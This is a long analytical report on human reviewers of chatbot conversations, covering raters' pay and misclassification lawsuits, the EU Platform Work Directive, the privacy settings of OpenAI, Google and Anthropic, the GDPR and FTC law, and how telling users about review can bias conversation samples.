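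Workers have had some success with the board before. Appen dismissed six of its Google raters in June 2023, citing business conditions. The raters alleged that the company was punishing them for organising, filed a complaint and were back at work before the end of the month. GlobalLogic's raters have organised with the Alphabet Workers Union, and in April 2025 they published a letter demanding fairer pay and job security, but this did not prevent the later dismissals.

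The Appen and GlobalLogic workers could use this route because they were, or claimed to be, employees. In the United States, independent contractors generally have no right to a minimum wage or overtime, and the law that protects organising doesn't cover them. Much of the litigation is therefore about whether platforms have given their workers the wrong status:

- Steve McKinney sued Scale AI in December 2024. He alleged that Outlier had promised him $25 an hour and paid a fraction of it, and that people who questioned their pay lost access to the company's Slack.
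- In May 2025 another contractor sued Surge AI, which supplies workers to Meta and OpenAI, over unpaid training and near-impossible time limits. The Los Angeles Times (*Surge AI is latest San Francisco startup accused of misclassifying its workers*, 2025) received no comment from the company.
- A class action against Mercor, still under way in Cook's account, concerns more than 30,000 professionals.
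- In July 2026 workers brought a further case in California on behalf of thousands of college students and others, as Morse (2026), in *AI Training Platform Misclassifies College Workers, Suit Says*, reported.

A court has given preliminary approval to a settlement of claims by Scale AI's workers in San Francisco. Scale denies wrongdoing, and a settlement would normally not decide whether such workers are employees. The US Department of Labor also investigated Scale's compliance with federal wage law but dropped the case in May 2025. Some workers can't easily sue as a group. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, cites a 2024 investigation of a platform used by Google whose terms required workers to give up their right to collective legal action.

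### What the European directive changes

EU countries have until 2 December 2026 to put the Platform Work Directive into national law. The directive covers companies that organise paid work by individuals at a customer's request, at least partly through a website or app, and that use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. It applies to work done in the EU, including work done entirely online, wherever the company is based.

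Outlier seems to fit this description when its freelancers work in France or Italy. The directive doesn't cover Lily reviewers in North America or GlobalLogic's American raters, even if the conversations they read come from Europeans. It may also not cover an outsourcing company that employs raters in an EU office on ordinary contracts, but those workers would already have employees' rights.

If the facts indicate that a platform controls and directs a worker, the directive presumes that the worker is an employee, and the platform has to prove otherwise. National law and practice, along with EU case law, determine what counts as control, so raters who do identical tasks could have a different status in Vienna than in Rome. Even if raters are self-employed, a platform may not collect their personal data while they aren't working, and a human must make any decision to close their accounts.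 Hiring people through an intermediary is not supposed to weaken these protections.

In Kenya, where no such directive applies, an association of data labellers is pushing for a code of conduct. According to AFP, the code would include employment contracts with fair pay, the right to take breaks, and psychological support for people who see harmful content.

### Do these conditions make the judgements worse?

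In the union's survey, more than half of workers with a set time per task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% said they were regularly given tasks without adequate training. Stackhouse warned Congress in May 2023 that the speed of the work could make Bard a "dangerous" product.

The survey recorded workers' opinions about accuracy, though, and didn't check their ratings. The sample was small, and workers with a grievance may have been more willing to answer a union's questions. Measuring how much rushed or badly paid work distorts reviewers' judgements would take an experiment in which some reviewers had more time, rest or pay than others. None of the evidence on chatbot reviewers described here includes one.

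Google told the Guardian that its quality raters help measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, a rushed rating won't directly introduce errors into Gemini, but it can still make Google's estimate of Gemini's error rate less accurate.

An example with invented numbers shows how haste could affect such a measurement. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's replies are bad, and reviewers never mark a good reply as bad. They catch 80% of the bad replies when they have ten minutes per conversation, but only 60% when they have five. In the same total time, they could read 1,000 conversations slowly or 2,000 quickly.

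| | Ten minutes each | Five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations read | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Bad replies among them | 50 | 100 |
| Bad replies caught | 40 | 60 |
| Reported rate | 4% | 3% |

The faster reviewers find more bad replies, so a developer that only wants examples to learn from might reasonably hurry them. But they also underestimate the share of bad replies by more. If the developer shortened the deadline when it released a new model, that share would seem to fall by a quarter even if the new model were no better.

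High turnover could cause similar errors. When a supplier dismisses 200 experienced raters and replaces them, the new raters may be stricter or more lenient, and the scores will change for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. A developer can allow for this by having old and new raters judge some of the same replies, but it must do so before the old raters leave.

Better pay may attract people who know more, but Lily's contractor, who earned more than $50 an hour, still described the work as largely repetitive.

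A developer could measure the effect of deadlines fairly cheaply. It would randomly assign conversations that specialists had already judged to reviewers who had either five or 15 minutes for each. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%, it would need about 700 conversations in each group, or somewhat more to allow for differences between reviewers. At $50 an hour, the reviewers' time would cost less than $12,000, not including the specialists' fees.

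## What are users told, and what can they refuse?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all say that people may read users' chats, and all let users refuse some of that reading. The table compares their current terms for personal accounts, with a separate row for business accounts.

| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Google (Gemini) | Anthropic (Claude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may read chats | Staff and service providers | Reviewers, including service providers | A small number of staff |
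| Where the company states this | Help page on consumer data | Privacy notice and the questions below it | Help page on sensitive data |
| Default for improvement review | On for Free, Plus and Pro | Text reportedly on, audio and video off | Reports differ |
| Effect of switching it off | Stops improvement review of new chats | Stops it for new chats, unless the user sends feedback | Stops improvement review |
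| What continues anyway | Access for abuse, support and legal matters | Safety review | Use of chats that safety classifiers flag |
| Temporary or incognito chats | Not used for improvement, kept up to 30 days | Not used for improvement, kept 72 hours | Not used to improve Claude |
| Business accounts | Excluded from improvement by default | No human review for training without permission | Not covered by the help page |
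| How long reviewed copies last | No period on the help page | Up to three years | No period on the help page |

Most of the information on defaults comes from news reports. Cox reported that ChatGPT's improvement setting is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans, and Tom's Hardware could not name a consumer chatbot where such a setting was off by default. However, Constantin (2026) reported in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that Anthropic reviews chats only from users who switch the setting on. Tom's Hardware and Constantin could both be right if Anthropic asks people to choose but shows them a switch that is already on. Someone who clicked through without reading would then count as having agreed.

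Google treats speech more cautiously than text, since improvement reviewers hear recordings only from users who have turned on a separate setting. But if Keep activity is on, Google uses the transcripts of spoken chats, so a reviewer may read what a man told Gemini about his divorce even if he never agreed to let anyone hear the recording.

### What the off switch leaves on

Users who refuse review for improvement can still have their conversations reviewed for safety. This includes temporary chats, which OpenAI may keep a copy of for up to 30 days for safety purposes. If a user saves a temporary chat, it becomes an ordinary chat and follows the account's improvement setting.

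Developers have good reason to let users refuse improvement review but not safety review. If users could opt out of safety review, people planning fraud or violence would be among the first to do so. Improvement review doesn't depend on any particular person's conversations, since one request for a wedding speech is about as useful as another, so a developer loses much less when users refuse it.

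In practice, safety and product improvement overlap. Anthropic may use flagged conversations to improve its safety models, and Google counts updating its safety classifiers as part of protecting people from harm. So a user who declined to help improve the chatbot may still help improve the software that monitors it. That seems defensible for a classifier that detects suicide risk, but many users who turned the setting off would probably not expect it.

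Users who refuse review can also lose some features. If Keep activity is off, Gemini can't connect to Google Workspace, which includes Gmail and Google Docs, and it can't carry out tasks in a remote browser. So a user who wants Gemini to find a hotel booking in her email must leave on the setting that lets reviewers read her chats. OpenAI lists its improvement setting separately from its memory controls, so a ChatGPT user can apparently refuse review and still have the chatbot remember that she is vegetarian.

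Google's feedback button creates a further exception. Even if Keep activity is off, Google can keep reviewed feedback, and the earlier chats sent with it, for up to three years instead of 72 hours. A user who reports a wrong recipe may not realise that the questions she asked about her health that morning will be sent too.

Business customers get better terms. On its page for organisations, Google promises that their content is not "human reviewed or otherwise used for Generative AI model training" outside the organisation without permission. This could rule out all human review or only review for training, and the difference might matter to a law firm considering whether to put client information into Gemini. Feedback from these accounts can include the prompt and the reply if the user leaves the relevant boxes ticked. Google may keep this feedback for up to 18 months but doesn't use it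 to train the models behind the service.

An employee has less control than these terms suggest, because the employer's administrator decides whether the Gemini app saves conversations and for how long. The employee is better protected from Google's reviewers than someone with a personal account, but the organisation controls that protection and can give Google permission on everyone's behalf.

### What deletion does not reach

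Gemini users can have their chats deleted automatically after three months. Google can still keep copies of reviewed chats for up to three years, which users who choose automatic deletion may not expect.

De-linking a chat from its user's account protects the user from the reviewer, but it also stops the user from withdrawing the chat. Google could reduce this problem by labelling each reviewed copy with a random code and separately storing the key that matches codes to accounts. It could then find and delete the copy when the user asks, but anyone who obtained the key could reconnect the chats to their users.

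OpenAI deletes chats that users clear within 30 days, unless it has already de-identified them and separated them from the user's account, or needs them for security or legal reasons. It does not state on its help page how long it keeps the de-identified copies.

OpenAI also says it logs all access to user content. It could presumably use those logs to tell users whether anyone has opened their chats, at least where it can still match a chat to an account. Users can learn that people may read their conversations, but the help page offers no way to find out whether anyone has.

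### The dispute of September 2026

While reporting on Project Lily, Cox found that OpenAI's website discussed human review mainly in connection with safety concerns and breaches of its terms. Cox asked OpenAI where it had told users that people might read their chats, but OpenAI didn't answer. After the story appeared, OpenAI pointed to a page on its website where it says people may review content to "improve model performance".

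OpenAI's current help page has a section on authorised human access, where the company names both its staff and "trusted service providers" among those who may access content. OpenAI also asks users not to enter sensitive information that they wouldn't want reviewed. Users who read the page carefully will learn that outside companies may be involved.

But a user has to read the right page to learn that people read conversations. The help page refers readers to another page on model improvement. There OpenAI explains that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations, describes how to opt out, and mentions steps to reduce the personal information in its training data, but doesn't mention that people read the conversations. A user could read that whole page, decide that she didn't mind software learning from her chats, and leave the setting on.

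She might have decided differently if she had known about the contractors. Many people would let a computer process an account of their miscarriage but would not want a stranger to read it. The two pages are consistent, since training can involve human ratings, but readers are unlikely to realize this unless they already know how developers train chatbots.

Even on the fuller page, the phrase "access user content" doesn't suggest anything on the scale of Project Lily. It could describe an engineer who opens one chat to fix a fault. The section on human access also doesn't mention that a reviewer may see a summary of the user's memories alongside the chat.

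Google's disclosure is more prominent. Its privacy notice for Gemini mentions human reviewers and, in the next sentence, warns users against entering anything confidential. The FAQ below the notice explains what reviewers do. Constantin reported that Gemini also displays a line saying that people review some saved chats. Anthropic addresses human review on a page titled, in part, "Who can view my conversations?", but users have to think to look for it.

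A developer could easily tell users more by putting one sentence beside the improvement setting, such as "People, including outside contractors, may read your chats." It could show the same sentence when someone opens an account and when they return after a long break. The notice might make users write differently, which gives developers a reason to hesitate.

### What users know about human review

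The evidence that users are unaware of human review is mostly indirect. One person who works with Lily's prompts told Cox that they didn't think users would imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. Cox thought most ChatGPT users probably don't know. Both judgements are plausible, but neither is based on asking users.

In some of the reviewed conversations, users asked ChatGPT to keep what they had written confidential, according to Cox. Some of these users probably believed that only a machine would see their words. Others may have meant something narrower. For example, a man who shares an account with his wife might not want the chatbot to mention a surprise party. It is unclear how many conversations contained such a request and how many did not.

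Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States about the privacy of chatbot data. They found that 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, and that users considered them more sensitive than email or social media posts. Yet nearly half had discussed health with a chatbot, and more than a third had discussed their finances. Tran and colleagues call this a stark disconnect between concern and behaviour.

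Users' ignorance of human review could explain part of that disconnect, but so could their need for help. People tell doctors and accountants sensitive things to get help, even though they know a person is listening. A user with a worrying lump may accept the chance that a reviewer will read about it in order to get a quick answer at midnight. These figures show how much users could lose if a reviewer recognised them, but not how many users know that reviewers exist.

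Measuring awareness takes some care, because the question can give away the answer. If a survey asks, "Did you know that people may read your chats?", some respondents will say yes to avoid looking naive. A better survey would ask people to mark statements as true or false and would include a false statement that sounds equally plausible. Say that 60% mark the true statement about human review as true, but 45% do the same for the false one. If 45% of the people who don't know the answer guess "true", the share who really know, *k*, satisfies:

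*k* + 0.45 × (1 − *k*) = 0.60

That gives a *k* of about 27%, less than half the share who appeared to know. With a random sample of about 400 people, the margin of error on each of the two percentages would be about five points. A developer could survey its own users this way for very little money, and repeat the survey after changing the notice to see whether more people understood it.

### The voice assistants of 2019

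A similar dispute arose over voice assistants in 2019. In April, Bloomberg reported that Amazon had thousands of people around the world listening to Alexa recordings. Amazon had told customers that it used their requests to train its speech software, but not explicitly that people listened. The wording had much the same gap as OpenAI's page on model improvement.

In July the Belgian broadcaster VRT NWS obtained more than 1,000 Google Assistant recordings, over 150 of them from devices that had started recording by accident. Google replied that its language experts reviewed about 0.2% of recordings and that it didn't connect those recordings with users' accounts. Later that month the Guardian reported on the contractors who listened to Siri recordings, and Apple said they heard less than 1% of each day's requests.

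Even at these percentages, a person who made 1,000 recordings in a year, about three a day, would have had an 86% chance of somebody hearing at least one, if Google picked recordings at random.

Public exposure led to changes within a few months that the companies' existing privacy pages had not brought about. Apple suspended its review programme in August, apologised, and restarted it later in the year for users who opted in, with only its own employees listening. Google paused its review of recordings in Europe after a German regulator intervened, and said in September that it would ask people to opt in, including existing users. Amazon made a smaller change, giving Alexa users a way to opt out.

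Lawsuits took much longer. In 2025 Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle claims about Siri, and in early 2026 Google agreed to pay $68 million over its assistant. Both companies denied wrongdoing. The main complaint in each case was that devices had recorded private conversations when users hadn't meant to activate them, so the settlements don't show how a court would treat human review of requests users made deliberately.

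The accidental recordings also limit the comparison with chatbots, because users type their messages to ChatGPT on purpose. No notice could have prepared people for reviewers hearing a kitchen argument they didn't know was being recorded. But a single typed conversation may reveal more than a year of deliberate voice commands. A request to Siri in 2019 was usually something like "set a timer for ten minutes", while people now write to chatbots at length about their marriages and illnesses.

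The 2019 disputes may also help explain why Google's terms are stricter for audio than for text. This makes some sense because a voice can identify a person and a recording may pick up other people in the room. But the stricter audio terms offer little protection to users when the words themselves are sensitive.

### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a company to tell people, when it collects their personal data, what it will use the data for, how long it will keep the data or how it will decide that, and who will receive the data, at least by category. The explanation has to be concise, easy to find and in plain language.

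None of these duties refers specifically to human readers. Outside contractors count as recipients, so a developer that uses them has to mention that category. Employees who act on the company's instructions generally don't count, so a developer whose own staff read chats could describe its purposes and recipients correctly without mentioning readers. Someone who objected would have to rely on the law's broader requirement to handle data fairly and transparently, and argue that "improving our models" doesn't lead an ordinary person to expect that people will read their chats.

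The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a situation similar to Lily's in *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, an EU body that handles failing banks, had collected comments from the shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte for assessment. Its privacy statement had not mentioned Deloitte. The Board argued that this didn't matter because Deloitte could not work out who had written what.

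As Constantin explains, the court held that the duty to inform people applies before any transfer, and that a judge must assess it from the point of view of the organisation that collected the data. So OpenAI can't excuse a missing notice by pointing out that reviewers don't see usernames, because it knew whose account each prompt came from when it collected the data. The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation's duty to inform closely follows the GDPR's.

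The ruling removes one possible defence but doesn't decide whether OpenAI gave sufficient notice, although Constantin considers that it settled the part of the law that matters for Lily. The Board had left Deloitte out of its statement, whereas OpenAI has a page that names service providers and gives model improvement as a reason for access. A regulator would have to decide whether users could easily find that page when they started to chat, and whether they would understand from it that contractors might read what they wrote. Showing that users could easily find the page seems harder for OpenAI.

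European users also have rights beyond the settings. Google relies on its "legitimate interests" as the legal basis for using chats to improve its products, and on consent for recordings. People can object when a company relies on legitimate interests, and the company then has to stop unless it can show compelling reasons to continue. Google accepts these objections through its Help Centre. It could probably show compelling reasons more easily for safety review than for review meant to improve products.

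People in the EU can also ask a company to delete their data, but the GDPR limits that right when the company can't tell whose data it holds. A Gemini user whose reviewed chat is no longer connected to her account might overcome this limit by supplying more information. For example, if she had saved the text of the chat, she could ask Google to search for it among the reviewed copies, though few people would know to do this.

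### Italy's fine and its annulment

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. According to Constantin, €9 million of this was for processing data without an adequate legal basis. The Garante also ordered a six-month information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet. It charged OpenAI with a lack of transparency, among other things, under the same GDPR provisions that would govern a notice about human review.

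In March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the decision and its fine on first appeal (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The court ruled only on which country's regulator had the power to act. Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop", a company with a base in one EU country deals mainly with that country's regulator. OpenAI had no such base when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022 or when the Garante opened its sanctions case in January 2024. Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish company as its EU establishment on 15 February 2024, nearly nine months before the Garante's decision.

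The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that OpenAI had completed before that date, and said it had sent Ireland the files on those that were continuing. The court rejected this distinction and held that the whole case should have moved to Ireland as soon as the Irish establishment gained recognition, because the Garante had not yet reached a final decision. The judge therefore did not examine OpenAI's other arguments, including those on transparency.

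The full reasons for the ruling show that it did not overturn the substance of the Garante's decision. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) said that it did, but was written the day after the ruling, before the full reasons came out. Whether ChatGPT's early privacy policy broke the law remains undecided.

*Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary on the judgment, argues that the court took power away from Italy without showing that Ireland ever gained it. If OpenAI's conduct ended before it had any base in Ireland, perhaps no regulator can now punish it. A company could then escape a pending fine by opening an office in the EU shortly before the decision. The commentary suggests that the Court of Justice may have to settle the matter. It isn't clear whether the Garante will take the case further. The web page for its decision, *Provvedimento del 2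 novembre 2024* (2024), now has only a notice that the authority has "temporarily removed" the text.

The consequences for reviewers of ChatGPT conversations are fairly limited. The court's case summary describes the transparency charge as shortcomings in OpenAI's privacy policy and doesn't mention human review, so even a victory for the Garante might have left open whether OpenAI's notice about reviewers was legal. The supposed enforcement gap shouldn't protect Lily either, since Lily was running in 2026, long after the Irish establishment gained recognition. An EU-wide case about Lily's notice would normally fall to the Irish regulator.

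### What American law requires

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies mainly on a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Under its long-standing test, a company deceives people if it says or omits something likely to mislead a reasonable customer about a matter that would affect their choices.

An omission about human review is harder to judge than a false promise that nobody reads users' chats, which would be an easy case. The FTC would have to show that a reasonable ChatGPT user would not expect human readers, that OpenAI's help page didn't correct that impression, and that the truth would have led some users to behave differently, for example by switching off the improvement setting. A sound survey of what users know would be useful evidence on the first point.

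In 2023 the FTC accused Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, of letting employees and contractors watch customers' private videos, partly to train algorithms, without adequately telling the customers or getting their consent. Ring's terms had claimed a right to use recordings for "product improvement and development", but the FTC did not accept that this general wording, buried in long documents, gave customers proper notice.

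Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million and to delete the algorithms it had derived from videos it reviewed unlawfully. For an AI developer, losing a model could cost far more than the payment. But Ring settled, so no court ruled on the FTC's argument, and the case involved videos from places such as bedrooms rather than chats. OpenAI's help page is also more explicit than the wording the FTC objected to, because it mentions access by people. The FTC's complaint would apply more closely to a developer that told users only that their chats help improve its models.

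## How does telling users change what the sample can show?

Telling users that people may read their conversations can distort a random sample in two ways. Some users take conversations out of the sampling frame, for example by opting out or opening a temporary chat. If those conversations differ from the rest, the sample has selection bias. Other users leave their conversations in the frame but write more guardedly, which researchers call reactivity. A developer can at least estimate how large the selection bias could be. Reactivity is harder to measure because there is no record of what people would otherwise have written.

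### How much the excluded conversations matter

Suppose 20% of a chatbot's conversations are outside the frame. A sensitive topic, such as self-harm, comes up in 6% of them and in 2% of the rest. The true rate is a weighted average:

(0.2 × 6%) + (0.8 × 2%) = 2.8%

Reviewers who draw a random sample from the frame will find a rate of about 2.0%. In general, if *w* is the excluded share, the error is:

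true rate − sample rate = *w* × (rate in excluded conversations − rate in included conversations)

In the example, the error is 0.2 × 4, or 0.8 percentage points. It would be zero if the excluded conversations were like the others, however many were excluded.

Reading more conversations doesn't correct the error, just as it doesn't resolve disagreement between reviewers. It would only make the developer more confident in a figure that is more than a quarter too low.

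The share of conversations excluded depends on both how many users opt out and how much they use the product. If 10% of users opt out and each have twice as many conversations as other users, about 18% of conversations cannot be sampled.

Errors from different excluded groups can also cancel out. Suppose 10% of conversations come from people who opted out, and 8% of those involve the topic. Another 30% come from business accounts, where only 0.5% do. If the rate in the remaining 60% is 2%, the sample's estimate is close to the true overall rate of 2.15%. But a developer that cares only about personal accounts should exclude business traffic, and the true rate is then 2.9%.

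Temporary chats probably bias the sample more than you would expect from their number, because users choose them one conversation at a time. If a woman asks for recipes in ordinary chats and opens a temporary one to ask about her miscarriage, the sampling frame still includes her as a user but contains only her chats about recipes.

Some users who opt out still have conversations included because they gave feedback. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) reports that at least two providers let a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down override an opt-out for the whole conversation. Since feedback is a poor basis for estimating rates, a developer should keep these conversations out of any random sample.

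A new notice can also create a false trend. Suppose every conversation is in the sampling frame in May, and 2.8% involve the topic. In June, a prominent notice leads users to withdraw the 20% described above. The measured rate falls to 2.0%, although users' conversations have not changed. A developer that had just updated its chatbot might attribute the fall to the update.

### Putting limits on the error

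If the developer can't examine the excluded conversations, it can calculate the true rate under different assumptions about them.

| Assumed rate in the excluded 20% | True rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 2.0% |
| 6% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 3.6% |
| 100% | 21.6% |

Without any assumption, the developer knows only that the true rate lies between 1.6% and 21.6%. The gap between these limits always equals the excluded share, which here is 20 percentage points.

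The limits are so wide because they allow for absurd cases, such as every excluded conversation being about self-harm. Working backwards from a rate that would change a decision is often more useful. For the true rate to reach 5%, the topic would have to come up in 17% of the excluded conversations, more than eight times the rate in the frame. The developer can then judge whether a difference that large is believable.

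A developer may also have some evidence about users who opt out. OpenAI's opt-out applies only to new conversations, so these users' earlier chats may still be available for sampling. If the topic came up in 4% of those chats, 4% is a better guess for the excluded group than 2%. It could still be too low, since some people presumably opt out because they are about to write something more private.

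Safety classifiers also provide some evidence about the excluded conversations, because they run even on chats that users have withdrawn from improvement review. A classifier with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.5% would flag about 5.3% of the excluded conversations in the example and 2.1% of the others. The ratio of these rates is 2.5, a little below the true ratio of three, because false positives make the two groups look more alike.

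### How many people opt out

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't appear to publish the share of users or conversations outside their sampling frames, so outsiders can't apply the formula to a real chatbot.

Health care gives a rough idea of how people use an opt-out. Patients in England can stop the National Health Service from sharing their confidential records for research and planning, and roughly one in 20 has done so. More than a million opted out in June 2021 alone, after publicity about a plan to collect family doctors' records centrally. If 5% of conversations were excluded from a chatbot's sampling frame and the rates were again 6% and 2%, the error would be only 0.2 percentage points. But the 5% figure doesn't account for temporary chats or business accounts, which could make a chatbot's excluded share much larger.

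Medical research also shows how much a consent rule can distort a dataset. The Registry of the Canadian Stroke Network at first needed patients' consent to collect their full data. Tu and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2004 that 39% of eligible patients took part in the first phase and 51% in the second. Among those who enrolled, 6.9% died in hospital, compared with 21.7% of those who didn't enroll. The death rate calculated from enrolled patients alone would have been about half the true rate of roughly 14%.

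Few of the missing patients had refused. More often, staff hadn't managed to approach them before they left hospital. An opt-in rule for chatbots would similarly lose everyone who never answered the question, while an opt-out rule loses only people who opt out. Opt-out rules therefore tend to exclude fewer people, though those people may be more unusual.

A developer also can't assume that the bias always runs in the same direction. A 2009 review in the *BMJ* covered 17 studies of consent to the use of medical records, in which about two-thirds of patients agreed. Those who agreed often differed from those who didn't, for example in age or health, but not consistently.

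### What people hold back when they think someone is watching

The best-known experiment on how people change their behavior when a human observes them used an animated interviewer on a screen. In *It's Only a Computer*, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues (2014) recruited 239 adults for a spoken health interview that included questions about symptoms such as poor sleep. They told some participants, chosen at random, that software ran the interviewer, and told the others that a colleague in another room could see and hear them and was choosing what the interviewer said. Separately, they varied whether a person or software was actually in control.

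People who believed that software was in control reported less fear of being judged (an average score of 16.5 against 18.6). They also scored lower on a test of how much people try to make a good impression (56.3 against 59.8). Whether a person was actually in control made no difference to either score.

The paper reports an effect size of 0.75 standard deviations for fear, but its averages and test statistic imply about 0.4, close to the 0.37 it reports for impression management. With an effect of 0.4, a randomly chosen person who believed in a human operator would be more fearful than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 61% of the time. The results for fear and impression management both only just reached statistical significance.

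These scores come from questionnaires, so they don't measure how much anyone revealed. But one participant complained about the people listening: "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." According to Pacific Standard's *I’d Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?*, a later journal article from the team found that people disclosed more when they thought they were speaking only to a computer.

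A chatbot notice probably has a smaller effect than the study found. The researchers told participants in person that someone was watching at that moment. They excluded 85 of the 239 from the analysis, partly because some hadn't understood who was supposed to be in control. A ChatGPT user who has read the help page knows only that a stranger might see the conversation later, without a username.

Other research suggests that people sometimes reveal more to a human. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which people disclosed more personal information, and found the conversation more supportive, when they thought their chatbot was a person. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the interview study, since people may open up to a human who answers them kindly and still dislike being overheard by one. A reviewer is more like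 someone overhearing, because they read the conversation without taking part in it.

People typing into a chat window may also forget that a human could be involved. In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, participants rated how strongly they agreed that they had chatted with a machine. The average rating was 5.9 among those who had used a chatbot, 5.1 among those who had typed to a human through a computer, and 3.1 among those who had met a human face to face.

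None of these experiments told people using an ordinary chatbot that a reviewer might read their messages later. Doing so would be the most direct test of whether the prospect of human review changes what people write, but no such test seems to have been published.

### Wikipedia after the surveillance revelations

Real-world evidence comes from Wikipedia traffic before and after June 2013, when newspapers revealed the US National Security Agency's online surveillance programmes. Penney (2016) tracked views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as dirty bombs, from January 2012 to August 2014. Average monthly views fell 19% after the revelations, from about 2.78 million to 2.25 million.

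Readership might have been changing anyway, so Penney fitted a model that separates a sudden drop from a longer trend:

monthly views = starting level + trend × month + sudden change in June 2013 + change in trend × months since June 2013

He removed the article on Hamas because two conflicts in Gaza had sharply increased its readership. The sudden drop estimated by the model was then about 24% of the previous month's views. But views of English Wikipedia as a whole fell by about 15% at the same time, so the general fall in traffic doesn't account for roughly nine percentage points of the drop.

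It's less clear that the effect lasted. Views went from rising each month before June 2013 to falling each month afterwards, but this change in trend is significant only when the Hamas article is excluded. Excluding it is reasonable, since the wars explain its peaks, but the claim of a lasting effect depends on that choice. Penney also cites a study of Bing searches by Preibusch, which found that people's privacy behaviour changed after the revelations but soon returned to normal.

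The readers in Penney's study after June 2013 were responding to months of front-page news about their governments, and some may have feared legal trouble. A line on a developer's help page is unlikely to have nearly as large an effect. Penney's results are more relevant to cases where a news story exposes human review.

OpenAI could apply his method to its own traffic by comparing how often sensitive topics came up before and after 14 September 2026, when Cox's story about Project Lily appeared. Business accounts could serve as a comparison group, because OpenAI already excluded them from improvement review by default. To separate reactivity from selection, OpenAI would need to count sensitive topics in all personal conversations, including those of people who opted out after the story, because otherwise their departure would look like a change in what people write.

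### A notice that few people read

A notice can change how people write only if they see it and remember it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which people saw a disclosure just before a chat and answered questions about it at the end. Nearly everyone (97.8%) remembered a label saying they were talking to an AI, but only 79.1% remembered a disclosure that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. Far more people will miss a notice on a help page, since it isn't placed directly in front of them.

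The average effect of a notice is roughly the share of conversations written by people who know about it, multiplied by the effect on those people. Suppose a sensitive topic would come up in 4% of conversations if nobody knew about reviewers, and people who know about them raise it half as often. If 10% of conversations come from people who know, the overall rate falls to 3.8%. If 80% of conversations do, it falls to 2.4%.

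A developer could measure the effect of telling users by showing a prominent sentence about human reviewers to a random half of new users. The other half would see the existing notice, so nobody would be less informed than they are now. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 4% to 2.4% in the share of conversations with a given label, the developer would need to label about 1,900 conversations in each group. Detecting a fall from 4% to 3.8% would take about 147,000 in each.

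People who do read a notice may change what they write in ways that mislead reviewers. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), participants used a chatbot with a panel that drew attention to private information. Seven said the study had made them think more about privacy and take more care with what they submit. One had started removing or faking private details. If a 71-year-old man tells a chatbot he is 50 and asks about a medicine, the reply may be right for a 50-year-old but dangerous for him, and the reviewer would mark it as accurate.

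Privacy settings can make people more willing to confide in a chatbot. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked 354 Americans who use chatbots for emotional or social support how various controls would affect their willingness to use one. The option to delete conversations or an account increased it most. The option to opt out of training increased it less, partly because participants struggled to understand how it worked. Many also doubted that the controls would do what they promised. Participants were answering about imagined chatbots and may behave differently with real ones.

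If the results do carry over, deletion is the control that most encourages people to confide in a chatbot. But deleting a Gemini chat doesn't remove a copy that a reviewer has already seen, so some of the openness that reviewers find may depend on users misunderstanding what deletion does.

### Actual traffic and unwatched traffic

A sample can represent a chatbot's traffic perfectly and still not show what people would write if they were sure nobody would read it. Suppose a sensitive topic would come up in 4% of conversations if users had that assurance. Once they know about reviewers, it comes up in 2.8% of all conversations and 2.0% of those in the sampling frame, the set from which the sample is drawn. The sample then underestimates unwatched behaviour by two percentage points. Users changing what they write (reactivity) accounts for 1.2 points, and the exclusion of some conversations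 from the frame (selection) accounts for 0.8. Adding the excluded conversations would correct only the selection error.

Whether the remaining 1.2 points matter depends on what the developer wants to know. If it wants to know how often its chatbot gives bad replies, actual traffic is the right thing to measure, because those are the replies people receive. If it wants to know how many of its users are thinking about suicide, reactivity could make its estimate much too low.

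A notice can also cause harm that reviewers can't see, because it changes what users write. For example, a woman might leave out how much she drinks because a contractor could read it, and the chatbot might then tell her that a painkiller is safe. The reply is reasonable given what she wrote, so a reviewer would have no reason to mark it down. Even reviewers who read every conversation wouldn't see that the notice had led to worse advice.

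Unwatched behaviour is hard to study because somebody has to record it. *The Impact of a Chatbot’s Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025) compared a chatbot that presented itself as remembering earlier conversations with one that acted like a stranger each time. The researchers kept the conversations from both. A developer could similarly tell some users that nobody would read their chats and then read them, but that would be lying to users about the thing they were deciding.

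### Public datasets such as WildChat

Researchers who can't see a developer's traffic often use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations. Its creators offered free access to OpenAI's models to people who agreed to let them collect and publish what they wrote. The conversations are subject to both kinds of error because people who didn't want strangers to read their chats could use another service, and those who stayed knew before they typed that their chats could be published.

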